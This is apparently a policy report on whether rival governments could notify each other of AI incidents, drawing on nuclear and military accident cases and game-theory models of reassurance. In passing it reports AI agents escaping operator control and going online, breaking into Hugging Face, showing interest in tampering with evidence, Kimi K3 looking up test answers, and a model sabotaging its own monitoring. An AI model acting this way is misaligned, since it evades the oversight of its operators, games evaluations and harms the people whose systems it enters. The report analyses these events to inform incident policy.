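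The air filter in Stockholm also indicated that the radioactivity came from a reactor accident rather than a bomb, because reactors and bombs produce radioactive substances in different proportions. Sweden therefore did not have to rely on Moscow's word to rule out a bomb.

### Near-misses and public ratings

The convention does not require states to report a near-miss, such as a reactor that came close to disaster but released nothing. Two newer systems partly fill that gap.

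The first is a private exchange between the companies and agencies that run power plants. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow in May 1989, with both American and Soviet members. Members send one another confidential reports on faults and near-misses, and their engineers inspect one another's plants in teams.

Chernobyl showed why operators needed to learn about incidents at other plants. The plant's former director told the Politburo that he and his staff had not known about a similar event at the Leningrad plant in 1975. But sharing a warning is not enough. After a problem with the control rods was discovered at Ignalina in 1983, the chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but nobody made them, and the matter was apparently forgotten.

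Nuclear plant operators in different countries rarely compete for customers, and a disaster at one plant can lead voters to close others. AI developers also share a reputation, but they compete directly, and an honest account of a near-miss may reveal how a company trains its models. American and Chinese developers would probably find it easier to exchange lessons about faulty test environments than about the training that made an agent misbehave. A confidential exchange also does little to reassure a rival government, because participants promise not to pass the reports on.

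The other system, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), is public. The IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency introduced it in 1990, and it runs from level 1 for an anomaly to level 7 for a major accident. A near-miss that releases nothing can still receive a rating, because ratings also depend on how many safety barriers failed. For example, a 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellós plant released no radioactive material but is rated level 3.

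Countries rate their own accidents, and their first rating can be badly wrong. NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES rating increased to level 7* reported that Japan's regulator raised its rating of Fukushima from level 5 to level 7 in April 2011, a month after the accident, because of new estimates of the total release. Like INES, an AI scale would be useful because a foreign minister can understand "level 2" faster than a technical report. It would need to allow for revisions, and it would be harder to build because nobody has a unit that measures loss of control as the becquerel measures radioactivity.

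### Proposals for an AI version

According to the IAEA's record of the 1986 conference, one delegate suggested that the new conventions could serve as a model for other dangerous industries, such as chemicals. Five weeks later a fire at a Swiss chemical warehouse poisoned the Rhine, and countries downstream complained that the warnings had come too late. In 1992 European governments agreed a convention on cross-border industrial accidents that includes a duty to notify.

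Recent proposals for AI use parts of this approach. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) draws on lessons from civil nuclear power, aviation and risky biological research, and recommends a legally mandatory domestic incident regime. A government would need something like this before it could notify other countries. But the proposal covers AI systems after deployment, so it could easily miss the July accident, in which an unreleased research model did most of the damage during testing.

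*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* addresses notification across borders more directly, proposing eight criteria that officials would apply in sequence to decide when to involve other countries. The criteria are meant to trigger escalation early enough for governments to help contain the problem, and to work for loss of control, cyber threats, mass manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes closed-door talks on the need for measurable "red lines" for AI and for institutions that could prevent or prepare for serious incidents.

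### What would replace fallout as the trigger?

The closest AI equivalent of the 1986 convention's trigger for notification would be a system that is acting outside its operators' control and has reached, or may reach, computers in another country. The words "or may reach" would require a warning before the damage was done.

This trigger would have covered the OpenAI escape of 20 September 2026, and it might already have applied in late May, when the company's agents first got online.

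But it would also catch too much. A small nuclear leak in Sichuan does not threaten Ohio, because fallout thins out with distance, but an AI agent with internet access can reach a server in Ohio as easily as one next door. Almost every escape to the internet therefore "may" cross a border, even if the model goes online only to look up the answers to a test, as Kimi K3 did. Governments would need a second condition, like the 1986 convention's condition about safety significance, to separate serious escapes from trivial ones. They could base it on what the agent did, such as whether it broke into a system, copied itself or resisted attempts to stop it. If they left the condition as vague as the nuclear one, each side could excuse its silence as Russia could in 2017.

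A trigger based on borders also leaves out contained events, such as a frontier model sabotaging its own monitoring inside a sealed laboratory. Negotiators of the 1986 convention rejected Italy's proposal to require reports of every significant release, whether or not it crossed a border.

### What would replace the monitoring stations?

The victims of AI accidents are the closest equivalent to Forsmark. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion in its own systems, and cloud companies and network security firms could notice others. But they can see much less than the Swedish scientists did, and Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. An agent can route its traffic through other countries, and there is no equivalent of the wind records that helped trace the fallout to the Soviet Union. An agent may also tamper with the evidence, which some of OpenAI's agents showed interest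 in doing in July.

An AI accident also lacks the kind of chemical evidence that distinguished a burning reactor from a bomb. An agent that breaks into a foreign ministry by mistake may leave the same traces as one ordered to do it. Developers could put an identifying tag on the traffic of their test agents so that a victim would at least know whom to ask, but an escaped agent might remove the tag, and a spy agency would not use one.

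Some partial substitutes already exist. Government institutes can test open-weight models for dangerous abilities without the developer's help, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. Outside investigators can examine a company's records if the company allows it. The two governments could also name a neutral technical body to compare evidence from the victim and the developer, much as the IAEA collects measurements from many countries. These options require, respectively, a published model, a willing company and a victim who has noticed something.

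States do not yet have an instrument that can detect a rival's AI incident when its effects stay contained. The state where the incident happened would know this, and would have to decide whether to report a failure it could probably keep secret. Governments have faced that decision before, with lost bombs, sunken submarines and false missile alarms.

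## Have rivals told each other about accidents when it mattered?

Hostile governments have told each other about accidents, sometimes within hours, but usually when the other side could already see that something had happened. The Soviet Union informed Washington within about a day when one of its missile submarines caught fire in the Atlantic in 1986. In 2022, India took two days to admit that it had accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan. When American computers in 1979 and Soviet ones in 1983 falsely indicated a nuclear attack, neither government seems to have told the other, although a 1971 agreement arguably required it. Prompt explanations have not always been believed. The United States called its 1999 bombing of a Chinese embassy an error the next day, but Beijing has never accepted that explanation.

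### The 1971 agreement and the false alarms

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents on 30 September 1971, during their talks on limiting strategic arms. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives the full text, which has four triggers:

- Each side must notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon (Article 2).
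- Each must also notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems (Article 3).
- Each must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction (Article 4).
- In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each may inform the other or ask for information (Article 5).

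Urgent messages were to go mainly over the hotline between the two capitals.

Article 3 is unusual because it requires a government to report what it has detected, whoever caused it. An officer who reported a strange object on radar would in effect be asking the other side what it was. A government that reported unknown AI agents in its missile warning network would be doing the same.

The first two duties apply only if the event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", and the state that has the information decides whether it does. There seems to be no public record of either government invoking them, though each had at least one good occasion to do so. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a large Soviet attack because training data had got into the live system. Moscow learned of this from the press, and Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Jimmy Carter.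 On 26 September 1983 the Soviet system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) lists this false alarm among the crises that made both capitals more worried about accidental war. There is no sign that Moscow told Washington at the time.

Either government could have argued that its officers dismissed the alarm before it created any risk of war. Each also had a strong reason to keep quiet, since notifying the enemy would have revealed that its own warning system could not be trusted. These false alarms are the closest nuclear equivalent of an AI failure that stays inside a laboratory, and the 1971 agreement did not lead to their disclosure.

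### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1983, a group led by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres, staffed day and night, where the United States and the Soviet Union could discuss nuclear doctrine and work together during an incident of nuclear terrorism. Soviet negotiators insisted on a narrower role. Under the agreement signed on 15 September 1987, the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry each set up a centre to send and receive the notifications that other treaties required.

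Narrow notification agreements have lasted. The two governments agree in advance on a format for each type of message, so staff can send one without asking a minister to approve it. For example, the 1988 launch agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range missile launch, with the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile would come down. Earlier agreements had covered only some of these launches, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988).

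The American centre employs diplomats, civil servants and technicians, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Its watch officers translate messages in six languages and pass them straight to the agencies that need them. Staff test the line to Moscow every two hours and make sure a person answers.

The centre's director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov figures that show how routine this work is. In 2022 the American centre exchanged roughly 5,000 messages with all its partners, and only 12 were classed as "service and miscellaneous". It sent 1,182 notifications under the New START nuclear arms treaty that year and received 891, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine in February. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty a year later, but both sides promised to keep giving notice of missile launches.

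The link can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the attack on the Pentagon cut the American military's line to Moscow just as the United States was raising the alert level of its forces. Washington used the centre to tell the Russian defence ministry about the alert and that it was "not directed at Russia", as Time also recounts. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush that day and offer help, so Moscow was probably not inclined to suspect an attack. The link worked when others failed, but the episode is weak evidence that a rival would believe such a message in harder circumstances.

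Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, thinks highly of the centres, but she and Zhukov admit there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an accidental escalation. They also observe that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages that its leaders do not constantly oversee, which would make the model harder to copy with Beijing.

### The submarine K-219, 1986

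On 3 October 1986, missile fuel leaked into a launch tube and exploded aboard K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying 16 ballistic missiles on patrol several hundred miles from Bermuda. Four sailors died, one of them after staying behind to shut down a reactor.

Moscow probably had no legal duty to tell anyone about the accident. It maintained that the weapons could not detonate, in which case Article 2 of the 1971 agreement would not apply. The new convention on nuclear accidents was not yet in force.

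Mikhail Gorbachev told President Ronald Reagan about the fire. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington, dates the message to 3 October, but Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1986) records it on 4 October and adds, "Seems Chernobyl had an effect." The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1986) reported that the message reached Reagan two hours before the Soviet news agency announced the fire. The delay was therefore more likely about a day. Gorbachev assured Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or contamination. Reagan offered help, and the White House praised the speed of the notice.

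The submarine sank on 6 October. According to notes of that day's CPSU Politburo session, Gorbachev asked what the Americans could learn if they raised the wreck. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, reminded him that they had already raised part of another Soviet submarine. The navy's commander, Vladimir Chernavin, replied that the design was old and held no new secrets, although punch cards used for the missiles might still be in a safe on board. Gorbachev also asked whether sabotage could have caused the loss, but Chernavin had no evidence of it.

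They decided to tell the Americans, their allies, the IAEA and the Soviet public, but they shaped the message to suit themselves. Gorbachev first suggested mentioning that radioactive material might leak at great depth after some time. By the end of the discussion he wanted to state that there was no threat of contamination. He also wanted to announce that Moscow was preparing further measures at the site, to discourage the Americans from trying to salvage the submarine.

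The notice helped keep relations calm before Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 October. The Politburo also gave up unusually little by sending it. American aircraft were already watching the rescue, so staying silent would have hidden very little, and the coming summit gave both leaders a reason to treat each other well. If the accident had happened to a new type of submarine under the Arctic ice, the Politburo would have faced a much harder choice.

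### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994 about the planned launch of three scientific rockets between 15 January and 10 February. It named the largest, a four-stage Black Brant XII, and listed where each stage would fall into the sea. It told the embassies that they did not need to reply.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected the rocket without knowing what it was. The Atomic Heritage Foundation notes that it was roughly the size of a Trident II, a nuclear missile that American submarines carry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the notice had reached the Russian foreign ministry but never got to the defence ministry, and that nobody has established why. Alternatively, someone may have registered the letter but failed to notice that this rocket was much bigger than the 600 or so that Norway had launched before.

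Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe this as perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls the world has seen, and say that President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate their nuclear briefcases. The evidence for this version is weak. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) sets out American and Russian accounts side by side, including an interview with Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the scene with the briefcase a day later. He points out that the Russian system is not designed to launch in response to a single missile, and rates the danger at 3 out of 10. Two days after the launch, the Russian newspaper Kommersant suggested that Yeltsin might have mentioned the briefcase on purpose, to impress the West, which had been talking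 about the Russian army's weakness.

Even on Podvig's account, the notice failed because it did not reach the people watching the radar. The Norwegians could not have known this, because they had not asked for a reply. In January 1999 Norway notified Russia of another research launch, and this time a spokesman for Russia's missile forces calmly announced that their sensors had tracked the rocket and found no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time* (1999). The main fix was apparently better communication between Russia's foreign and defence ministries.

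### The embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Late on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 other people. No accident agreement between the United States and China covered the event, but the US government had to explain it at once.

The United States was quick to admit that it had bombed the Chinese embassy by mistake. *U.S. Deeply Regrets Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), a joint statement by the US defense secretary and the director of the CIA, called the bombing an error on 8 May, and Secretary of State Madeleine Albright apologised in a letter the same day. But a State Department official, Stanley Roth, told Congress later that month that Chinese state media had held back the American apologies for several crucial days, and that there had been an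 "inexplicable delay" before President Jiang Zemin would take President Bill Clinton's call (testimony reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *The Effects on US-China Relations of the Accidental Bombing*, 1999). By the time the two presidents spoke on 14 May, protesters had damaged American missions in several Chinese cities, and Beijing had suspended high-level military exchanges and the dialogue on human rights.

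The detailed explanation took almost six weeks. On 17 June, the American envoy, Pickering, told Chinese officials that the bombs had been meant for a Yugoslav military procurement office some 300 metres from the embassy (*Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, 1999). An intelligence officer had the office's street address but not its coordinates, and worked out its position by assuming that the street's house numbers ran parallel to those on other streets. The military teaches this method for navigating on the ground, and it is far too imprecise for aiming bombs. The databases that should have caught the mistake still showed the embassy at the site it had left in 1996. Another intelligence officer suspected the building was the wrong one, but missed phone calls and poor follow-up kept those doubts from reaching senior commanders.

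Pickering also conceded that some of the first American statements had been "confused and contradictory", and that the embassy's correct address was in the phone book, which made the American explanation harder to believe. According to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*, China answered that the United States must have known where the embassy was, and called the explanation unconvincing.

Washington had given a rival an embarrassingly full account of how it chose and checked its targets, and had gained little trust. The account may still have had some practical value, because the two governments agreed on compensation without agreeing on the cause. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* records agreements on $4.5 million for the victims in July and $28 million for the building in December.

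Beijing doubted that the bombing was an accident partly because it respected American technology. An intelligence service that could guide a bomb through a particular roof seemed unlikely to misread a street plan. Chinese officials might find it just as hard to believe that a leading American AI company had lost track of its own agents for a week.

### The collision near Hainan, 2001

On the morning of 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged American plane landed at a military base on Hainan island, where the Chinese authorities detained its crew of 24.

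Both militaries knew within minutes of the 2001 collision that something had happened, but American officials could not find anyone in Beijing to talk to. In an interview published by ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, Darryl Johnson of the State Department recalled that the Chinese foreign ministry received the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, at 7 p.m., almost 12 hours after the collision. Prueher remembered a call at about nine. Tang (2009), then the Chinese foreign minister, puts the collision at 9:07 a.m. in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* and complains that American commanders publicised it at 3 p.m. without mentioning the Chinese pilot. The Americans went public because they had received no answer, and the announcement made the Chinese side angrier.

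Johnson blamed the silence on the lack of a Chinese operations centre staffed around the clock. It was a Sunday, and most senior leaders were reportedly out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. Prueher instead told The Wire China (2026) that Chinese officials wanted a plan before they talked to anyone. A duty officer would solve the staffing problem, but if officials may not reply until their leaders have settled on a position, neither a duty officer nor a faster line will get a quicker reply.

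According to Stars and Stripes, the two countries had never settled the working details of their 1998 maritime agreement, such as how crews would exchange call signs and radio frequencies. The American pilot sent a distress call before landing, and the two sides never established whether the base received it.

Prueher and his Chinese counterparts then spent two days arguing about who had hit whom. Kenneth Lieberthal, a China scholar who had worked in the Clinton White House, advised him that Beijing would never admit fault, so Prueher asked Washington to let him drop the question. In his *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, Prueher (2001) wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death, and used the same words about the plane's entry into Chinese airspace. Tang treated this as an apology, but the Americans insisted it was not one.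 The crew went home after 11 days.

Chinese diplomats repeatedly brought up the Belgrade bombing during these talks. They had not accepted the American explanation that the bombing was an accident, which made it harder for the United States to convince them that the next incident was one too.

### India's stray missile and the Chinese balloon

India and Pakistan agreed in 2007 to notify each other immediately of accidents relating to nuclear weapons that could spread fallout or risk a nuclear war. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and landed near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged property but killed nobody.

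Pakistan's military announced the intrusion on the evening of 10 March. India acknowledged it a day later, blaming a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. The missile carried no warhead and was of a type India treats as conventional, so India could argue that the 2007 agreement did not apply, but Pakistani radar operators could not see what the missile was carrying. Pakistan also complained that India had not used the hotline between the two armies. In August India dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, which was hard to reconcile with its first account of a technical fault. India refused Pakistan's request for a joint investigation.

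Pakistan protested but did not retaliate. It may have held back in large part because only one missile came and it did little harm. Indian notification played no part in its restraint.

China acted similarly over the 2023 balloon. The balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January. American diplomats raised it privately with the Chinese embassy on 1 February, and the Pentagon announced it the next day. Beijing gave its explanation on 3 February, calling the balloon a civilian weather airship that had blown off course and expressing regret. If it was civilian, international aviation rules required China to get permission before flying it across another country. The United States shot it down on 4 February, and the Chinese military then refused the American defense secretary's call.

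American officials never believed that the balloon was civilian, but some came to think that winds had blown it off course. The Pentagon later assessed that it had not collected intelligence over the United States. The most important part of China's message, that nobody had ordered the flight across America, may therefore have been true. But it arrived late, alongside a claim that Washington considered false, and did little to help Beijing.

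### Two technical channels

In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear centres for questions about serious cyber incidents, and added a direct telephone line between senior security officials. On 31 October 2016 the Obama administration used the cyber channel to warn Moscow about Russian interference in the upcoming American election. Russia has denied the interference ever since.

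The message reached the right people, but the victim was complaining about what it believed was a deliberate operation rather than an accident, and no procedure for clearing up misunderstandings could have settled that. The channel has seen little traffic. The American centre counted only 26 cyber messages between 2017 and 2022, including those exchanged with European partners. Governments could also end up using an AI incident channel mainly to accuse each other of hacking.

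Satellites are a more encouraging case. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, a NASA official responsible for space sustainability, told a conference in Sydney that China's space agency had just contacted NASA about a possible collision for the first time. The Chinese agency recommended that NASA keep its satellite on course while China moved its own. NASA had been sending such notes to China for years, even though an American law restricts its cooperation with Chinese agencies.

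Both sides track objects in orbit, so the Chinese message revealed almost nothing secret, and NASA could check it against its own data. The message also concerned an event that had not happened yet, so there was no one to blame.

### The cases compared

| Case | What was owed | Who told whom, and when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-219, 1986 | Probably nothing | Gorbachev told Reagan, within about a day | American thanks; summit went ahead |
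| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Notice by custom | Norway wrote to embassies five weeks before | Radar crews did not know; brief alarm |
| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | No specific duty to notify | Washington called it an error the next day; full account after almost six weeks | Beijing rejected the account but accepted compensation |
| EP-3 collision, 2001 | Consultation under a 1998 agreement without working details | The US embassy called at once; Chinese officials met the ambassador some 10 to 12 hours later | Crew held for 11 days |
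| Election interference, 2016 | Nothing fixed; a channel for questions existed | Washington warned Moscow, months after the hacking began | Denial |
| Indian missile, 2022 | Doubtful under the 2007 agreement | India admitted it after two days, following Pakistan's announcement | Protest; no retaliation |
| Chinese balloon, 2023 | Prior permission, if civilian | China explained it six days after it entered American airspace | Balloon shot down; defence call refused |
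| Satellite approach, 2025 | Nothing | China told NASA before the closest approach | China offered to move its satellite |

Formal duties explain very little about when rivals have told each other about accidents. The two messages that worked best, in 1986 and 2025, were both voluntary. Where a relevant agreement existed, as between India and Pakistan, its notification requirement was narrow enough that the state responsible for the accident could stay silent. Agreements seem to help more by giving officials a communication line they use every day than by compelling anyone to make an awkward admission.

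Whether the accident had hurt the recipient mattered more. Gorbachev was reporting a disaster to his own navy, and China was offering to move its own satellite. Neither was asking the Americans to forgive anything. The embassy bombing in Belgrade and the collision near Hainan had killed Chinese citizens, and Beijing needed to show its public that someone would be held responsible. An AI notice could fall into either group. A warning that a model has escaped but not yet done any damage resembles the satellite message, whereas an admission that an agent has shut down a rival's hospital would lead to the same demands for blame as the embassy bombing.

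Messages also failed after they arrived. The Norwegian letter got no further than one ministry, Chinese media held back the apologies of 1999, and in 2001 nobody in Beijing had the authority to answer. A better notice would not have fixed any of these problems. The nuclear centres deal with the first one well, because each is connected to the agencies that need its messages, but they cannot make a leader take a call or publish the other side's apology.

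### Why these cases are a poor sample

These eight cases all became public, so they may not be representative. Successes may be missing, because a private message that quickly settled a misunderstanding would leave little for reporters to find. Accidents that a government hid completely are missing too, and nobody can say which group is larger.

Historians also have better records for some countries than for others. They can read the Politburo's discussion of K-219 because a copy of the notes reached the Library of Congress. There is no comparable record of what Jiang Zemin's colleagues said in April 2001, so Soviet leaders may look more thoughtful partly because their deliberations are available. The most detailed accounts of the Hainan incident come from diplomats defending their own side.

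None of the eight cases led to war, even when the sender was slow or the recipient disbelieved the message, so they cannot show that notification prevented one. Almost all of them were also visible from outside, which makes them a poor guide to failures that a rival cannot see. One such failure, the Soviet false alarm of 1983, became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and its officers were free to talk.

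## How could admitting an AI failure reassure a rival?

An admission of failure should reassure a rival only if a hostile or careless state would be less likely to make it. The admission might help the rival tell an accident from an attack, or defend itself in time. It might also suggest that the sender catches its own failures, and a run of honest admissions could make later ones easier to believe. Practical warnings need the least trust, because the rival can act on them without deciding what the sender intended. Failures that stay inside a laboratory are the hardest case, because the rival can check almost nothing and cannot tell when the sender has left a failure unreported.

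### Telling an accident from an attack

A government that finds AI agents in its networks has to decide whether someone sent them deliberately. *How to De-Escalate a Cyber Conflict* (2022) points out that adversaries may also disagree about what counts as escalation. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says attackers may become harder to identify if many of them use similar AI tools, or if an AI can imitate another attacker's style. It also says AI may help defenders sort through the evidence.

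*Bayes' rule* shows how far a notice should change the victim's mind, by revising a probability according to how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose a state has traced an intrusion to a rival's AI agent and thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. Suppose also that the rival would report 80% of its real accidents and disguise 20% of its attacks by sending a false notice. These numbers, like those in the other worked examples below, are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

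Out of 100 such intrusions, 50 are accidents and 50 are attacks. The rival sends notices for 40 of the accidents and 10 of the attacks, so 10 of the 50 notices are false. After a notice, the chance of an attack is therefore:

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

The rival stays silent about the other 50 intrusions. Since 40 of those are attacks, a victim that receives no notice would raise its estimate of the chance of an attack to 80%. If attackers sent notices as often as honest senders did, that estimate would stay at 50% whether or not a notice came.

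| Illustrative case | Accidents notified | Attacks disguised | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at the start | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Attackers copy honest senders | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Sender often unaware of its accidents | 40% | 20% | 33% | 57% |
| Victim starts out 90% sure of an attack | 80% | 20% | 69% | 97% |

The third case is realistic for AI, since OpenAI took nine days in July to discover what its agents had done. When a government often doesn't know about its own country's accidents, a rival can infer little from its silence. The last case shows why the same notice might satisfy a friendly government but not a hostile one. A victim that was nearly certain of an attack before the notice would still think an attack more likely than not after it.

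In the first case, the rival receives a notice half the time, which lowers its suspicion to 20%, and hears nothing the other half, which raises it to 80%. The average is still 50%, so a notification system does not make a rival that reasons correctly less suspicious on average. The rival benefits because it can hold back after accidents and take precautions against attacks, where before it had to treat both alike.

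The victim will hold back only if it thinks the other side is likely enough to be peaceful. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, use a standard model in which each side chooses peace or conflict. Mutual peace is worth 1 to a side that prefers peace, and mutual conflict is worth 0. Striking a peaceful opponent is worth *g*, which is less than 1, and staying peaceful while the opponent strikes is worth −*ℓ*. Restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will be peaceful is at least *ℓ* / (1 + *ℓ* − *g*). If *g* is 0.6 and *ℓ* is 1, this threshold is about 71%. Suppose the victim treats an accident as a sign of peaceful intent. A notice in the first case of the table makes it 80% confident, which is enough for restraint. In the third case it is only 67% confident, so the notice lowers its fear but doesn't change what it does.

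Notification can also prevent a single mistake from leading to lasting conflict. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes *misperception*, seeing an adversary's action wrongly, from *misunderstanding*, not knowing what the adversary has seen. In its model, two states that would both prefer peace meet repeatedly, and each sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. If both know about the mistake, they eventually settle into peace, because the wrongly suspected state can excuse the other's hostile response. If only the mistaken state knows what it saw, the other sees unprovoked hostility and responds with hostility, and a single early mistake can trap them in permanent conflict. This can happen even when mistakes are very rare, partly because a state then has little reason to suspect one.

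An army may not know that its AI agent has strayed into a rival's air-defence network. If the rival then puts its forces on alert, the army's commanders may think it is preparing to attack. A question from the rival could do as much good as a notice from the army, since the commanders would learn what the rival thought it had seen.

Admitting a failure reassures a rival most when the event looks like an attack. It also helps when an accident crosses a border and the victim can't see its cause, as with the flood of false bookings at a foreign port. It does little when the event is contained, because the rival has seen no intrusion that needs explaining.

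### Why would an attacker not send the same notice?

The calculation depends on attackers sending false notices less often than honest states send true ones. *Cheap talk* is communication that requires no sacrifice from the sender and binds nobody. Patell and Guest describe private diplomatic assurances as a standard example, and a bare message that "this was an accident" is another.

Cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want some of the same things. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything and be believed if both sides want the same response, but the receiver should ignore the message if one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the cases in between. Suppose a government knows how serious an AI escape was on a scale from 0 to 100, and wants its rival to respond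 a little more mildly than the rival would if it also knew. If the rival believed exact scores, the government would report 55 when the truth was 60, so the rival can't trust exact scores. The government can still credibly report a broad band, such as "minor" or "serious", because reporting the wrong band would change the rival's response by more than the government wants. The further apart their interests are, the fewer bands they can use. Without supporting evidence, rivals may therefore be able to believe only a coarse rating.

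States can better reassure rivals with *costly signals*, which are actions that a dishonest sender would lose too much by taking. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Mikhail Gorbachev sent such a signal in the late 1980s, when he pulled Soviet forces back from Europe without waiting for the West to do the same. A leader planning to expand would have wanted to keep them there.

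Yoder (2026) stresses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal is credible only if a dishonest sender would lose something by sending it, though an honest sender need not. Embarrassment alone therefore does not make an admission believable. Patell and Guest make a similar point about a state that might gain overwhelming power through AI. If it secretly meant to dominate its rivals, it would have even more reason than a peaceful state to make sacrifices to keep them calm while it was still vulnerable.

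An attacker that sends a false accident notice early gives up its anonymity. Hugging Face spent days in July without knowing whose agents had broken in, and a government behind such an attack would have exposed itself by announcing an accident. Once the victim has traced the agents, the attacker has almost nothing to lose by calling the attack an accident. A rival should therefore give far more weight to a notice that arrives before it has traced the agents than to the same notice sent afterward. An attacker that expects to be caught might still falsely report an accident early, and would find this easier if the two governments had a channel in which such excuses were normal.

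Yoder gives three reasons why reassurance is harder than making a threat believable:

- A rising power has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it plans to do later. American observers had this difficulty with China in the early 2000s.
- Reassuring signals usually cost honest states something too, so honest states may not send them. A leader who threatens war and backs down may lose face at home, but voters seldom punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival.
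- The receiver may not know which of the sender's aims a signal reflects. Beijing could accept that an American company had honestly reported a runaway shopping agent and learn nothing about the Pentagon's plans for AI.

There is little direct evidence on how well any of this works between governments. Yoder and Haynes (2020) noted the shortage of empirical work on reassurance between states and tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments.

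### When does silence become suspicious?

Silence after an accident can hurt a state even if nobody accuses it of lying. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how silence can hurt people who can withhold information but cannot falsify it. Economists call this reasoning *unravelling*, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* explains it plainly.

Suppose every AI laboratory had exactly one incident last year, graded from 1 (trivial) to 5 (grave), and each could publish or hide its grade. A laboratory with a 1 would publish it. Observers would then know that every silent laboratory had at least a 2. A laboratory with a 2 would therefore publish as well, to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so, by the same reasoning, would those with a 3 and then a 4. Only laboratories with a 5 would have any reason to stay silent, so observers would know that any silent laboratory had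 a 5.

If this worked between states, a notification agreement would almost enforce itself. But AI incidents often don't meet the conditions it requires. Grossman and Milgrom assumed that the sender cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places their approach at one end of a range and Crawford and Sobel's, in which the sender can lie freely, at the other. An incident notice falls somewhere between them, because a rival can check some of it.

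The audience must also know that the sender has something to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why company managers keep quiet about information that would move the share price. If investors think a manager may simply have no news, a manager with bad news can hide among those who have none. Contained AI failures offer the same cover. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain American laboratory lost control of a model this month, and expects to hear about half of such failures. If no notice comes, the chance falls to about 5%:

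0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%

When a rival has seen no sign of an AI failure, silence reassures it slightly, and a state that hid a failure suffers no penalty for doing so. After a visible intrusion, the rival knows that something happened but may not know whether the other government has found out yet. It should therefore treat silence on the first day as much weaker evidence of concealment than silence after it has asked a direct question.

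Unravelling also requires the two sides to agree on what counts as good news, because the state with the best news has to speak first. A report that a laboratory caught a very capable model trying to escape might comfort a rival that fears accidents and alarm one that fears American power. A government that can't predict the reaction may prefer to say nothing, especially since a notice also gives away information. In laboratory experiments, people have also been less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. They became more suspicious once they learned after each round what the silent players had hidden, but rival governments rarely get such feedback.

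### Which parts of a notice could a rival check?

A state hit by an AI agent can check some statements in a notice against its own records. Other statements concern events inside the sender's country, or things the sender says did not happen.

| Statement in the notice | What the rival could compare it with | How much it could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| "The agents were ours" | Stolen credentials, network addresses and times in its own logs | Much, if the details match |
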